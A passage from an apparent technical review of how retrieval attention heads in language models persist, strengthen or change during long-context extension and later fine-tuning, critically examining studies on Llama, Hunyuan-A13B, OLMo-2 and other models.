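When randomly chosen heads selected the tokens to boost, Qwen3-8B scored 20 at 16K, almost the same as with no boost. The retrieval heads were therefore still identifying useful tokens that the rest of the model underused. These inputs all fit within the models' native windows, so dilution also occurs in models that haven't been extended. After YaRN extended Qwen3-8B's window from 32K to 128K, DySCO added 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, so YaRN's temperature had not recovered all the performance lost to dilution.

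The boost applies to all heads, so the gains don't show that stronger retrieval heads alone would have been enough. The boost also did almost nothing for Qwen3-8B at 32K. The path task needs several correct lookups in a row, and a selection of up to 8,192 tokens can cover a quarter of a 32K input, so many wrong connections can get the same boost as the right one.

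## Retrieval heads before and after long-context training

Rescaling and dilution change what a retrieval head does before the model has trained on any long text. Long-context training could then restore the old retrieval heads or shift retrieval to other heads. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the retrieval score, concluded in a 2024 preprint that after extension to between 32K and 128K tokens "it is still the same set of heads that perform information retrieval". They kept this conclusion in the 2025 ICLR version. Later measurements support it for the strongest heads, but it rests on less evidence than its wording suggests.

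### One pair of Llama models

Wu and colleagues list two models that they could compare with an extended version of the same size. These are Llama-2-7B, with a version extended to 80K tokens, and Yi-6B, with a version extended to 200K. They gave every head a retrieval score and then correlated the scores of heads in the same layer and position across models. The conference version by Wu and colleagues gives these correlations:

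| Models compared | What differs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its 80K version | long-context training | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version | chat fine-tuning | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Mixtral-8x7B | conversion to a mixture of experts | 0.91 |
| Models from different families | separate pretraining | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The near-zero values in the last row are expected. Head numbers are arbitrary, so nothing makes heads with the same number serve the same function in two separately trained models. The row is still a useful check because it shows that the method doesn't produce high correlations by itself.

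Only the first row is about context extension. The correlation matrix leaves out the Yi models, so the numerical evidence comes from one pair of 7-billion-parameter models. Extension changed the scores slightly more than chat fine-tuning or conversion did, but there is only one pair of each kind, so the difference means little.

Wu and colleagues call the correlation of 0.84 both Spearman and Pearson, and how much it shows depends on which it is. A Spearman correlation compares the heads' ranks, while a Pearson correlation compares their scores, so a few very high scores can dominate it. The documentation for their code, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, lists the ten strongest heads in the 80K model. The top three score 0.94, 0.92 and 0.80, and the tenth scores 0.40. About 70 percent of the model's heads score zero.

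If these ten heads had the same scores before extension and all the other heads swapped scores at random, the Pearson correlation would still be roughly 0.75, assuming the 20 or so weaker retrieval heads average 0.2. A correlation of 0.84 would therefore be good evidence that the strongest heads stayed the same, but weak evidence about the others.

The 80K Llama model's needle accuracy was 63.6 percent when Wu and colleagues masked its 20 strongest heads and 94.7 percent when they masked 20 random heads. As they masked more of the strongest heads, the model first left out parts of the needle and then increasingly made up an answer.

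Mistral-7B-Instruct was also tested on questions about recent news articles. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered its score by 9.2 points compared with masking 50 random heads, and masking 100 lowered it by 23.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model solved 45.1 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Masking 100 retrieval heads cut this to 2.0 percent, but masking 100 random heads cut it to 21.3 percent, so masking that many heads does a lot of general damage.

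These experiments show that the high-scoring heads are needed after extension. They do not show that the same heads were equally necessary before it, because the original Llama-2-7B was not included. Wu and colleagues tested something close to rank, the second of the four senses in which a head can keep its function. They did not compare the effect of removing a head, or its share of the work, between the original and extended models.

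### Scoring a 4K model on 50K texts

Another problem with the comparison is that Llama-2-7B has a native window of 4,096 tokens, but the 20 text lengths used for scoring went up to 50,000. If Wu and colleagues spaced the lengths evenly, the first three were about 1,000, 3,600 and 6,200 tokens, so only two fit in the original model's window. They mention no exception for this model.

Llama-2-7B could not have copied the needle from the longer texts unless its rotary position embeddings were rescaled. Even a head that copied every word at the two shortest lengths and nothing at the other 18 would average 0.1, just short of the threshold, so the model would have had no retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues nevertheless show retrieval heads in it, so they probably either scored it on shorter texts or rescaled the embeddings.

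It seems more likely that Wu and colleagues tested the original model on shorter texts. Their code has a setting for maximum length, and the documentation recommends lowering it to 5,000 tokens for users who are short of time or memory, because a few samples are enough to find some of the strongest heads. In that case, the correlation compares the original model on short texts with the extended model on mostly long ones. This would be good evidence that heads that copy over short distances before extension also copy over long distances afterwards. If Wu and colleagues rescaled the rotation instead, both models were tested on long texts, and the correlation mainly shows what training changed after the rescaling.

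The strongest heads stay the same under either reading, because a mismatch in text length would more likely lower the correlation than raise it to 0.84. The mismatch matters more for the size of the scores, since a head's average could rise or fall between the two models because of the texts alone. The comparison therefore can't show whether long-context training strengthened any head.

### The Hunyuan-A13B study

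*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that tracked one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, through training. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. It has 1,024 attention heads and 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time.

Liang and colleagues extended the window from 32K to 64K tokens by raising the rotary base from 500,000 to 2 million and trained the model on another 200 billion tokens. Documents longer than 32K tokens made up three quarters of the data, and the rest was short text like that used in pretraining.

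This is a mild extension. In a 128-dimension head with the old base, rotary pairs 42 to 63 do not complete a full turn within 32K tokens. The new base slows these pairs by factors of 2.5 to 3.9, though a factor of 2 would have been enough to keep them within their trained angles at 64K.

Liang and colleagues took a fact from the long-context benchmark LongBio and hid it in a text. They then gave the model the text, the question and the correct answer, and calculated each head's retrieval score. Wu and colleagues had instead let the model write the answer. Supplying the answer lets researchers score heads even when the model would have answered wrongly, which is useful early in training. But the scores cover only one kind of copying, and other tasks can rely on other heads. For this reason, *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) scored heads separately on each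 dataset.

At each checkpoint, Liang and colleagues ranked all the heads by retrieval score. They compared the 30 strongest with those at the previous checkpoint and calculated the rank correlation over all heads:

| Training tokens | Top-30 heads that stayed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 |
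| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.89 |

Two random sets of 30 heads would have about one head in common, so the overlap is far above chance at every stage. The number of heads scoring above 0.1 also rose during training, as did the average score of the heads that started above 0.1.

The rise in that average is the clearest evidence that training strengthens existing retrieval heads. The average covers a fixed set of heads, so new retrieval heads cannot have caused the rise. The heads selected the right word more often, but their scores don't measure how much more attention they gave it.

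Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of context length separately from the needle's distance to the question. They kept that distance fixed, for instance at 16K tokens, and added more text before the needle. Before long-context training, the model's perplexity on the answer rose as the text grew, but after training it stayed low in most cases.

The rotation between the needle and the question was the same throughout this test, so the original model's difficulty came from the added text. This fits attention dilution and suggests that training made the right passage stand out more. But the added text also reached distances beyond the original 32K window, where unfamiliar rotation angles could have drawn attention to it.

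### Head scores and benchmark results

Liang and colleagues propose retrieval heads as a cheap way to monitor long-context training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly, tested it on texts of 32K to 64K tokens, and correlated the results with four measurements taken before fine-tuning. The benchmarks were the question-answering part of RULER, MRCR and LongBio. The correlations with needle perplexity are negative because lower perplexity is better, so the table reverses their sign:

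| Measurement before fine-tuning | RULER | MRCR | LongBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of retrieval heads | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Average score of the initial retrieval heads | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Needle accuracy | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Needle perplexity | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The correlations are high, but they come from six checkpoints of one training run. Most of the quantities improved during training, and anything else that grew steadily over the run would also have correlated with the benchmarks. None of the four measurements has a statistically significant correlation with LongBio, even though the texts used to score the heads came from that benchmark.

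Needle perplexity predicted all three benchmarks better than either head measurement did, and it doesn't require fine-tuning or access to attention weights. The reason to monitor heads is therefore that they help explain an improvement.

A researcher who looked only at needle accuracy would have concluded that the retrieval heads had finished adapting while the model was still improving. Needle accuracy was near its maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100 percent from 50 billion. RULER scores rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion tokens, and needle perplexity kept falling until about 150 billion.

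### How many heads lasted the whole run

Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve and that long-context training mainly amplifies them. High overlap between neighbouring checkpoints doesn't prove this, because small changes can add up. The five stages replaced 6, 1, 2, 2 and 2 of the top 30 heads, or 13 in total, so at least 17 of the original 30 must be in the final top 30. All 30 could be there if every original head that dropped out came back.

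The number of original heads still in the top 30 is probably well above 17. If every head in the top 30 had been equally likely to drop out, about 19 of the original heads would have remained. But heads near rank 30 are the easiest to displace because others have almost the same score, so much of the later turnover may have been the same few heads moving in and out of the top 30. Scoring one checkpoint twice on different texts would show how many replacements come from measurement noise. Comparing the first and last checkpoints directly would show how many of the original heads remained.

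The first stage needs a different explanation because it replaced six heads in 20 billion tokens, while each of the last three stages replaced two in 50 billion. During that first stage, the model also had to adapt to the new rotary base and a different data mix. The overlaps don't separate these causes, so either or both could explain the largest shift in the run. Someone who compared only later checkpoints would miss this shift.

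The starting point also limits the conclusion. Hunyuan-A13B already had a 32K window, eight times that of Llama-2-7B, so its retrieval heads had probably adapted to long distances before the extension, which only doubled the window. Extending a model from 4K to 128K might replace more of its retrieval heads. Liang and colleagues studied attention patterns and ranks, but not causal effects. They didn't remove any heads, and they list intervening on retrieval heads as future work.

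### Small models extended from 4K to 256K

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* contains a direct comparison from start to end over a much larger extension. Researchers at Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, trained models with 600 million parameters on 100 billion tokens at a length of 4,096. They then trained them on another 8 billion tokens at 262,144, which is 64 times as long. They tried three head widths, with three training runs for each, and counted heads with a retrieval score of at least 0.1 on single-needle tasks. The counts below are averages over the three runs:

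| Dimensions per head | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads before | After | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Across all nine runs, 51 of the 52 original retrieval heads still passed the threshold after long-context training, and 14 other heads newly passed it. The new retrieval heads were mostly in the models with the narrowest heads, where the number of retrieval heads rose by three quarters. In some models, training therefore spread retrieval over more heads, so an original head may do a smaller share of it.

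This retention rate isn't directly comparable with the much lower 24 of 30 in Hunyuan's first stage, because it uses a fixed score threshold rather than a ranking. A head falls below a fixed threshold only if its own score falls, but it can drop out of the top 30 when other heads overtake it, even if its own score has risen. Some of the six heads that left Hunyuan's top 30 may therefore have been retrieving as well as before.

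The small models also avoided the main difficulty of ordinary context extension because their rotary position embeddings did not need rescaling. In the full-attention layers, only 64 dimensions of each head rotate, with a base of 100. The slowest pair completes a turn in about 540 tokens, so training had covered every rotation angle before extension. The result is therefore evidence about long-context training alone, and the same heads might not have kept their function as well if the rotary base had changed.

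To score the models before extension, the researchers multiplied the query at position p by

ln(4,000 + p) / ln 4,000

which reaches about 1.5 at the end of the 256K window. This offsets some of the dilution on long texts. The extended models got no such help. The comparison is therefore fair to the short-window models as a test of which heads can retrieve, but it doesn't measure how much strength those heads gained in training.

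### Retrieval heads in OLMo-2's pretraining

If pretraining creates retrieval heads, they should also exist in a model whose context window was never extended. OLMo-2-7B is a good test because its developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. *Olmo 3* describes OLMo-2's successor as their first model with long-context capabilities, so OLMo-2's heads formed without an extension stage.

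Bayram counted retrieval heads at 45 of these checkpoints, from 84 billion to 3.86 trillion training tokens. At the first checkpoint, about 100 of the model's 1,024 heads were already retrieval heads. The count stayed near that level until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads are absent at the start of training and form abruptly and late.

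The checkpoints do not support the second half of that conclusion for retrieval heads as a whole, since about 100 of them were present at the first measurement. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives further evidence that the basic ability to copy from context appears very early. In short prompts that repeated a label, OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct label first at every checkpoint tested, beginning at 42 billion tokens. Removing 16 duplicate-token heads took away the model's preference for the repeated label from the first checkpoint on. This task is simpler than finding a passphrase in thousands of tokens, and a harder kind of retrieval, based on an item's class, developed last, so some late growth in retrieval is plausible.

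The late jump is harder to interpret because Bayram found only 87 retrieval heads in the finished model, fewer than at the first checkpoint and less than a third of the lowest count on the plateau. Bayram does not explain the gap.

The count of retrieval heads depends on the text lengths and the threshold, so different test settings could account for some of the drop. But the finished model had 81, 85 and 87 retrieval heads in three runs with different random samples, and 95 in a separate run with other settings. These differences are far too small to explain a drop from 300 or more. Bayram also reports using the same detection method for the checkpoints and the finished model, so unless an unreported setting differed, something other than the test settings caused the drop.

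*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) notes that all 45 checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, while the released model also went through a second stage, called mid-training. This stage, which comes before context extension, could have concentrated retrieval in fewer heads. That would be a far larger change than any Liang and colleagues saw in 200 billion tokens of long-context training, during which the number of retrieval heads rose. If mid-training did concentrate retrieval, it can reorganise retrieval more than extension does.

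A third possibility is that most of the extra heads on the plateau were not copying anything. A head passes Bayram's test if its strongest attention falls anywhere on the needle, even if it isn't on the word the model is about to write. On the plateau, between 29 and 44 percent of all heads passed, far more than the 3 to 6 percent that passed Wu and colleagues' stricter test in other models. When Bayram also scored the finished OLMo-2 with a measure closer to copying, only 47 percent of the heads selected by either method were selected by both.

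Attention sinks could make such a loose test unstable. The needle is an unusual sentence in a long text, so many heads may attend to it more than to anything except the sink. If the sinks weakened slightly during pretraining, the needle would become the strongest target in hundreds of heads at once, although none of them had learned to copy. The count would fall again when the sinks recovered. Bayram did not measure attention to sinks in this series, so this explanation is untested.

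The count at one checkpoint makes an unstable measurement more likely than a real loss of heads. At step 700,000, in the middle of the plateau, the count dropped to 112 and then recovered. Checkpoints are 20,000 steps (about 84 billion tokens) apart, and ordinary pretraining seems unlikely to destroy and rebuild 200 or more retrieval heads that quickly. Bayram treats the dip as a passing disturbance, but 112 is closer to the finished model's count than the plateau level is.

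Despite the uncertainty about the plateau, these results show that a model can form working retrieval heads without long-context training, since every checkpoint had about 100 or more and the finished model cannot retrieve without its 87. But Bayram reports only how many heads passed the test at each checkpoint, not which ones, so it is unclear whether the finished model's 87 heads were among the roughly 100 at the first checkpoint.

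All of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints are public, including those from before and after its context extension. Scoring the attention heads in these checkpoints with the same strict copying test, on the same texts, would show which heads retrieve at the end of pretraining, after mid-training and after extension. Removing the same heads at each stage would show whether the model still depends on them.

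## How training recruits heads and changes what reaches them

In the small models with narrow heads, long-context training raised the average number of retrieval heads from four to seven. Extension adds no heads, so the extra three already existed and were doing something else or very little. Training could have turned them into retrieval heads by changing their weights or the vectors they receive from earlier layers.

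A higher retrieval score after training can reflect strengthening, recruitment or repurposing. A strengthened head does its old job more reliably or with more attention. A recruited head starts contributing to a task it did not contribute to before. A repurposed head loses one role and gains another. Since most heads perform several operations and can gain one without losing the rest, researchers have to measure both roles in the same head before and after training to show repurposing.

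### Fewer heads on synthetic data

In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett extended the context windows of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct from 8K to 32K tokens. They raised the rotary base (to about 6.3 million in Llama) and trained only the attention layers, with LoRA, on at most 1,400 examples of a single task. One of the tasks was MuSiQue, a set of questions that take three steps to answer, such as which country a certain film's director was born in.

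They also trained models on synthetic versions of each task. Some versions kept the real names but padded the text with repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." Others replaced the names with four-character codes. The most artificial one asked the model to follow a chain of entries through a list of dictionaries. These are the results for Llama on MuSiQue, where F1 measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

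| Training data | Heads with a positive retrieval score | Share also found with real data | F1 on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | | 0.45 |
| Real names, repeated filler | 112 | 76% | 0.41 |
| Codes for names, repeated filler | 74 | 82% | 0.34 |
| Dictionary look-up | 100 | 87% | 0.32 |

Only 13 percent of Llama's heads had a positive score with real data, so the overlaps are far above chance. Most of the heads found with synthetic data were also found with real data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that poor synthetic data trains fewer of the heads that the real task needs.

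The counts are weaker evidence for this than they look. Any score above zero qualified a head, and the scores for this task came from only about 40 texts, so a head that copied one word once would be included. In the comparison with the 74-head model, the heads that both models used scored 0.11 on average, while those found only with real data scored 0.05, so the heads missing from the synthetic set were mostly weak.

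A bigger problem is that each model was scored on its own kind of data. The 129 heads come from real questions and the 74 from texts full of codes, so part of the gap may be due to the test texts. In Mistral, the pattern was reversed, with real MuSiQue questions giving 111 heads and the synthetic versions giving between 126 and 178. The study also has no scores from before extension, so it can't show which heads training recruited and which were already retrieving.

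### Different tasks use different retrieval heads

Zhao and colleagues also compared head scores across tasks. Besides MuSiQue, they used questions that a single paragraph answers, and a citation task in which the model has to name the two documents out of ten that support a statement. They scored the citation task twice, once for heads that copy the document's number and once for heads that attend to the supporting text. The table gives the cosine similarity between sets of scores, where 1 means that the scores are proportional and 0 means that no head scores on both:

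| Tasks compared | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph and three-step questions | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Three-step questions and copying document numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| One-paragraph questions and copying document numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Three-step questions and finding supporting text | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| One-paragraph questions and finding supporting text | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Copying document numbers and finding supporting text | 0.08 | 0.07 |

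Most of these rows compare models trained on different tasks, so training may account for some of the differences. The last row is the exception, because both sets of scores come from the citation task. The model evidently uses one group of heads to find the right passage and an almost entirely different group to copy its number. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the scoring, since a head needed to copy only one word of the supporting text to get credit.

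Claims about "the retrieval heads" of an extended model apply only to the task that researchers used to score them. A head that seems newly recruited on one task may already have been active on another before the extension.

### Copying head outputs from a better model

The models trained on synthetic data did worse on real questions even though they shared most of their retrieval heads with the model trained on real data. To see whether the shared heads were responsible, Zhao and colleagues used activation patching on real questions. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads in the weaker model with those from the model trained on real data, at every input token but not while the weaker model wrote its answer. They patched heads that scored above zero in both models, heads that did so only in the better model, and random heads. The best result came from a Llama model trained on dictionary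 look-up and tested on one-paragraph questions. Patching 71 shared heads raised its score from 0.48 to 0.73, which closed about three quarters of the gap to the better model. Patching random heads raised it only to 0.50.

Other cases went differently:

| Patched model and test | Unpatched | Shared heads | Heads from the better model only | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dictionary data, one-paragraph questions | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
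| Llama, real names with filler, one-paragraph questions | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Llama, codes in varied text, three-step questions | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Mistral, dictionary data, one-paragraph questions | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama with all layers trained, dictionary data, one-paragraph questions | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Patching the shared heads beat both alternatives in 11 of the 17 Llama models with attention-only training. When the researchers trained all of Llama's layers instead, patching heads found only in the better model was more often the best choice. In the best case, the published overlaps leave only about 56 heads that scored in the better model alone, too few to make up the reported group of 71.

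Zhao and colleagues suggest that the shared heads learned to work with different inputs. Training on synthetic data may change the earlier layers, so that the retrieval heads adapt to vectors that real text doesn't produce. They offer this as one explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it. Patching replaces a head's output, which depends on both its inputs and its weights, and the weights also differed between the models. Patching can also help without repairing anything, because if a head in the better model has already retrieved the answer, its output at the last input token can carry that answer into the weaker model.

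A more direct test would patch the heads' inputs and leave their weights alone, or swap only their weights.

### Training with the head matrices frozen

The researchers at Preferred Networks came closer to separating weights from inputs. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, they repeated the extension of their small models from 4K to 256K tokens with every head's query, key, value and output matrices frozen. The rest of the network, 83 percent of the parameters, still learned. The table shows average scores on RULER from 4K to 256K. As before, query scaling means sharpening the short-window model's attention on long texts without any training:

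| Dimensions per head | Short-window model | With query scaling | Trained, matrices frozen | Trained in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 17.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 38.9 | 41.2 |

Training with these matrices frozen produced 82 to 90 percent of the improvement from full training. Updating them added only about two points at every width. But for the narrowest heads, training with frozen matrices did no better on average than query scaling alone. The three runs varied widely, with one scoring seven points higher than query scaling and the other two scoring two and five points lower.

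In the narrow-head models, the average number of retrieval heads rose from four to seven whether or not the matrices were frozen. Across all nine runs, 65 heads passed the threshold after full training, and 60 of them also passed in the matching run with frozen matrices, so most of these heads did not need new matrices to start retrieving.

A change in input can have this effect because a head computes its query and key from the vectors it receives. Suppose an earlier layer starts marking the relevant word more clearly, which raises a head's margin for that word from 5 to 10. In a text of 131,072 tokens, the word's share of the head's attention rises from 0.11 percent to 14 percent, with no change to the head's weights.

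However, the heads were not completely fixed. These models normalise each query and key and then multiply every dimension by a learned gain, and the gains stayed trainable. Changing them could sharpen a head's attention or make it rely more on some dimensions than others. Sharpening alone probably doesn't explain the new heads, since the count of four already included query scaling, but the change in how much each dimension counts could have contributed. Some of the new heads may also have scored just below the threshold before training, in which case training only strengthened them.

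Looped language models run the same layers several times in a row, so each head has the same weights on every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) measured how each head's attention pattern changed from one pass to the next. About half of the change was common to all heads, and its size closely followed how much the model's internal state had changed, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. Looping is not context extension, but the result shows that attention patterns can change when only the inputs differ.

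### What pretraining makes possible

The design of the original model matters a great deal in OlmPool, a set of 26 comparable models that Bertsch and colleagues trained. This suggests that long-context training can't recruit whatever heads a task needs. They trained the models partly because Llama 3's context window is very easy to extend. According to Ai2's announcement of the models, *OlmPool* (2026), outsiders couldn't tell whether this was due to Llama 3's architecture or its unpublished training data.

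Bertsch and colleagues pretrained each model on 140 billion tokens and extended it to 64K with another 10 billion, using the same data throughout. They varied four design choices:

- normalising queries and keys
- making several heads share keys and values
- limiting most layers to a sliding window
- pretraining at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192

After extension, scores on the long-context benchmark HELMET at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Llama 3's architecture was among the best, so its data can't fully explain why it extends so easily.

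The choices lowered scores more in combination. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model whose heads had their own keys and values, but by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared them. By itself, the number of the four choices used in a model explained 67 percent of the variation in scores.

After 50 billion tokens of extension training, the worst architecture still scored lower than Llama 3's did after 1 billion. All four architectural choices restrict what heads can do or learn. For example, a head with normalised queries can't raise its attention scores by producing longer query vectors, though it can still use the learned gains.

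The head measurements don't confirm that retrieval heads are the reason. Models with normalised queries and keys paid less attention to the needle while reading, but this was at best weakly related to their benchmark scores. While the models wrote their answers, retrieval scores were very low and differed little between models. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the models may be too weak for this measurement, or that something else governs long-context ability this early in training. The share of attention on the first 100 tokens, where attention sinks usually are, predicted benchmark scores better. It explained 38 percent of the variation, and models with stronger sinks tended to score higher.

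### Reasoning training can undo long-range recall

Developers usually train a model further after extending it, and this can damage retrieval again. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, studied hybrid models, which keep ordinary attention in a few layers and use a cheaper substitute in the rest. They fine-tuned the models for 100 steps on worked solutions to maths problems, with sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. These are the accuracies of the 9-billion-parameter model HypeNet-9B on one needle test, in percent:

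| Version | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.2 | 95.8 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| After reasoning fine-tuning | 89.0 | 64.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Same, with old query and key matrices restored | 92.6 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 19.6 |
| After ordinary instruction tuning | 86.4 | 97.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |

Reasoning fine-tuning improved retrieval at 32K but nearly destroyed it at 256K, so testing only at 32K would have missed the damage. Instruction tuning did not harm retrieval at any length, which suggests that the reasoning data caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself.

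Zhou and colleagues argue that worked solutions mostly train heads to attend to nearby tokens, because each step depends mainly on the one before. In one HypeNet model, they measured training signals that faded exponentially with distance. Their proof that this must happen has a gap, because it bounds the average of the signals, in which positive and negative values can cancel, rather than their average size. They acknowledge that the argument would also apply to ordinary text.

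Restoring the old query and key matrices recovered about half of the loss at 128K and less than a fifth at 256K. The rest of the damage must involve other weights, including those that shape what the heads receive. In a smaller model, HypeNet-2B, freezing the query and key matrices during reasoning fine-tuning prevented most of the damage, but not all of it. Accuracy at 128K fell from 88.0 to 48.4 percent after normal fine-tuning, and to 76.4 percent when the matrices were frozen.

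The effect on individual heads is less clear. In the worst-affected layer of a third HypeNet model, 25 of 32 heads attended to closer tokens on average after fine-tuning. But attention to a sink at the start of the text counts as very distant, so a head that moved attention from the sink to nearby tokens would show the same shift even if it had never retrieved anything. Zhou and colleagues did not compare retrieval scores before and after fine-tuning.

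Scores fell by different amounts in models with ordinary attention in every layer. On the same needle test at 64K, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 95.8 to 92.6 percent. On a harder needle test, Mistral-7B fell from 81.0 to 4.8 percent, and restoring the old query and key matrices in a quarter of the layers raised its score only to 5.4 percent. Damage to these matrices could still have contributed to the drop, because the researchers didn't restore them in the other layers.

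### Has any head changed jobs?

The strengthening of existing heads has the best support. Liang and colleagues found that the average score of a fixed set of retrieval heads in Hunyuan-A13B rose during long-context training. Fine-tuning on a single task can have a similar effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examined a task where a model must identify who receives something in a sentence. After fine-tuning, removing the heads that originally did this changed the result much more than before, and more components took part in the task.

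The evidence for recruitment during context extension comes from the Preferred Networks models, where a group of heads newly passed the retrieval threshold. This is good evidence that more heads end up retrieving, but nobody tested what those heads did before or whether they still do it.

No study covered here shows that context extension repurposes heads, but heads do seem to change roles during pretraining. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) sorted heads by their part in recalling facts and found the most turnover among heads tied to specific answers, while general-purpose heads were more stable. Of the heads that were answer-specific at either of the last two checkpoints, only a fifth were answer-specific at both. Turnover this high between neighbouring checkpoints may partly reflect unstable labels.

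A head is repurposed when it loses one role and gains another. The heads that lost long-range recall in the hybrid models could have been repurposed if they took on a local role that helps with reasoning, but showing this would require measuring the new role. For context extension, evidence that heads lose an old role is missing. Such a loss would most likely appear on short inputs, where researchers identified most head roles.

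## What extension changes on short inputs

If researchers identified a head's role on a 400-token input, that role still applies after extension only if the extended model handles short text as the original did. Rescaling the rotation can change how the model handles short text because it shifts attention scores at short distances too, unless the software turns the scaling off for short inputs. Long-context training can also change it, because the model uses the retrained weights for texts of any length.

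The first effect is easy to estimate for the standard induction test, in which each token of the second copy must attend to one about 200 tokens back. In the running example at s = 8, YaRN changes the slowest pair's angle at that distance by only 0.02 radians and pair 46's by 0.23. Pair 32's angle changes by 1.4 radians, which would reduce a contribution from its maximum to 13 percent of that value. Induction heads that match tokens through slow pairs should therefore pass the test much as before, while heads that rely on medium pairs might not.

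### Drift inside the old window

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, measured both effects in Llama 3 8B. They gave the original model and its extended versions the same 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens, which just fill the original window. For every token they compared the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes on, by cosine similarity. They also compared the attention weights of each head by their KL divergence:

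Σ a ln(a / a′), summed over the tokens the head can read

Here a is a token's weight in the original model and a′ its weight in the extended one. The divergence is zero if the two sets of weights are identical. Dong and colleagues took both measurements after raising the rotary base from 500,000 and again after long-context training:

| Extended window | New base | Similarity before training | Similarity after | Divergence before (× 10⁻⁵) | Divergence after (× 10⁻⁵) |
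|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
| 128K | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| 262K | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

They trained the first two versions on 1 billion tokens each. The third is a public model that the company Gradient AI extended from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.

Training moved all three models back towards the original, although its only objective was to predict the next token in long documents. It removed three quarters of the attention divergence in the 128K version. But a similarity of 0.94 still means an angle of roughly 20 degrees between the old and new vectors, so heads in the extended model receive different inputs even on text that the original could handle.

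The divergences look too small. A value of 6.74 × 10⁻⁵ would mean that attention had hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 0.83. The calculation may also have divided by the number of tokens in the text. Multiplying by 8,192 to undo that gives 0.55 before training and 0.14 after. If a head used to give one token all its attention, a divergence of 0.55 would mean that it now gives that token 58 percent, and 0.14 would mean 87 percent. The comparison between rows holds whether or not this explanation is right.

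Dong and colleagues also checked whether drift correlates with lower scores on MMLU, a four-choice exam. They used 15 extended versions of Llama 3 8B, and trained most of them on 256 million tokens per extension step. The models' similarity to the original ranged from 0.86 to 0.95, and they kept between 86 and 96 percent of their original MMLU scores. In the published values, the correlation between similarity and retained score is 0.95.

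The two quantities are closely related, but both fall as the scaling gets more extreme, so the relationship doesn't prove that drift causes the loss. MMLU is also a crude measure of changes in heads. One version with a base of 5 × 10²⁰ still scored 56.5, compared with 64.8 for the original and 25 for guessing, even though only 10 of its 64 rotary pairs complete a turn in 8,192 tokens.

### An average that hardly moved

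Zhong and colleagues, whose entropy results linked diffuse attention to failed needle tests, reached a very different conclusion about short inputs. They compared the average attention of Llama 2 7B with that of its scaled versions on texts of 2,048 tokens, half its native window. They also compared each version's attention at 8,192 tokens with that of Llama 3, which has a native window of that length. Lower values mean more similar attention:

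| Comparison | PI | YaRN | NTK-aware | Unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Llama 2 at 2,048 tokens | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| With Llama 3 at 8,192 tokens | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 2.57 |

They conclude from the first row that YaRN and NTK-aware scaling do not affect attention patterns within the native window. They call the measure Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that can't exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Five of the values are higher, so the calculation must differ from the usual one, and only the order of the values is usable. PI changed attention most, which fits the damage it does to the fast pairs. It is impossible to say whether 0.05 is a small change without knowing the scale.

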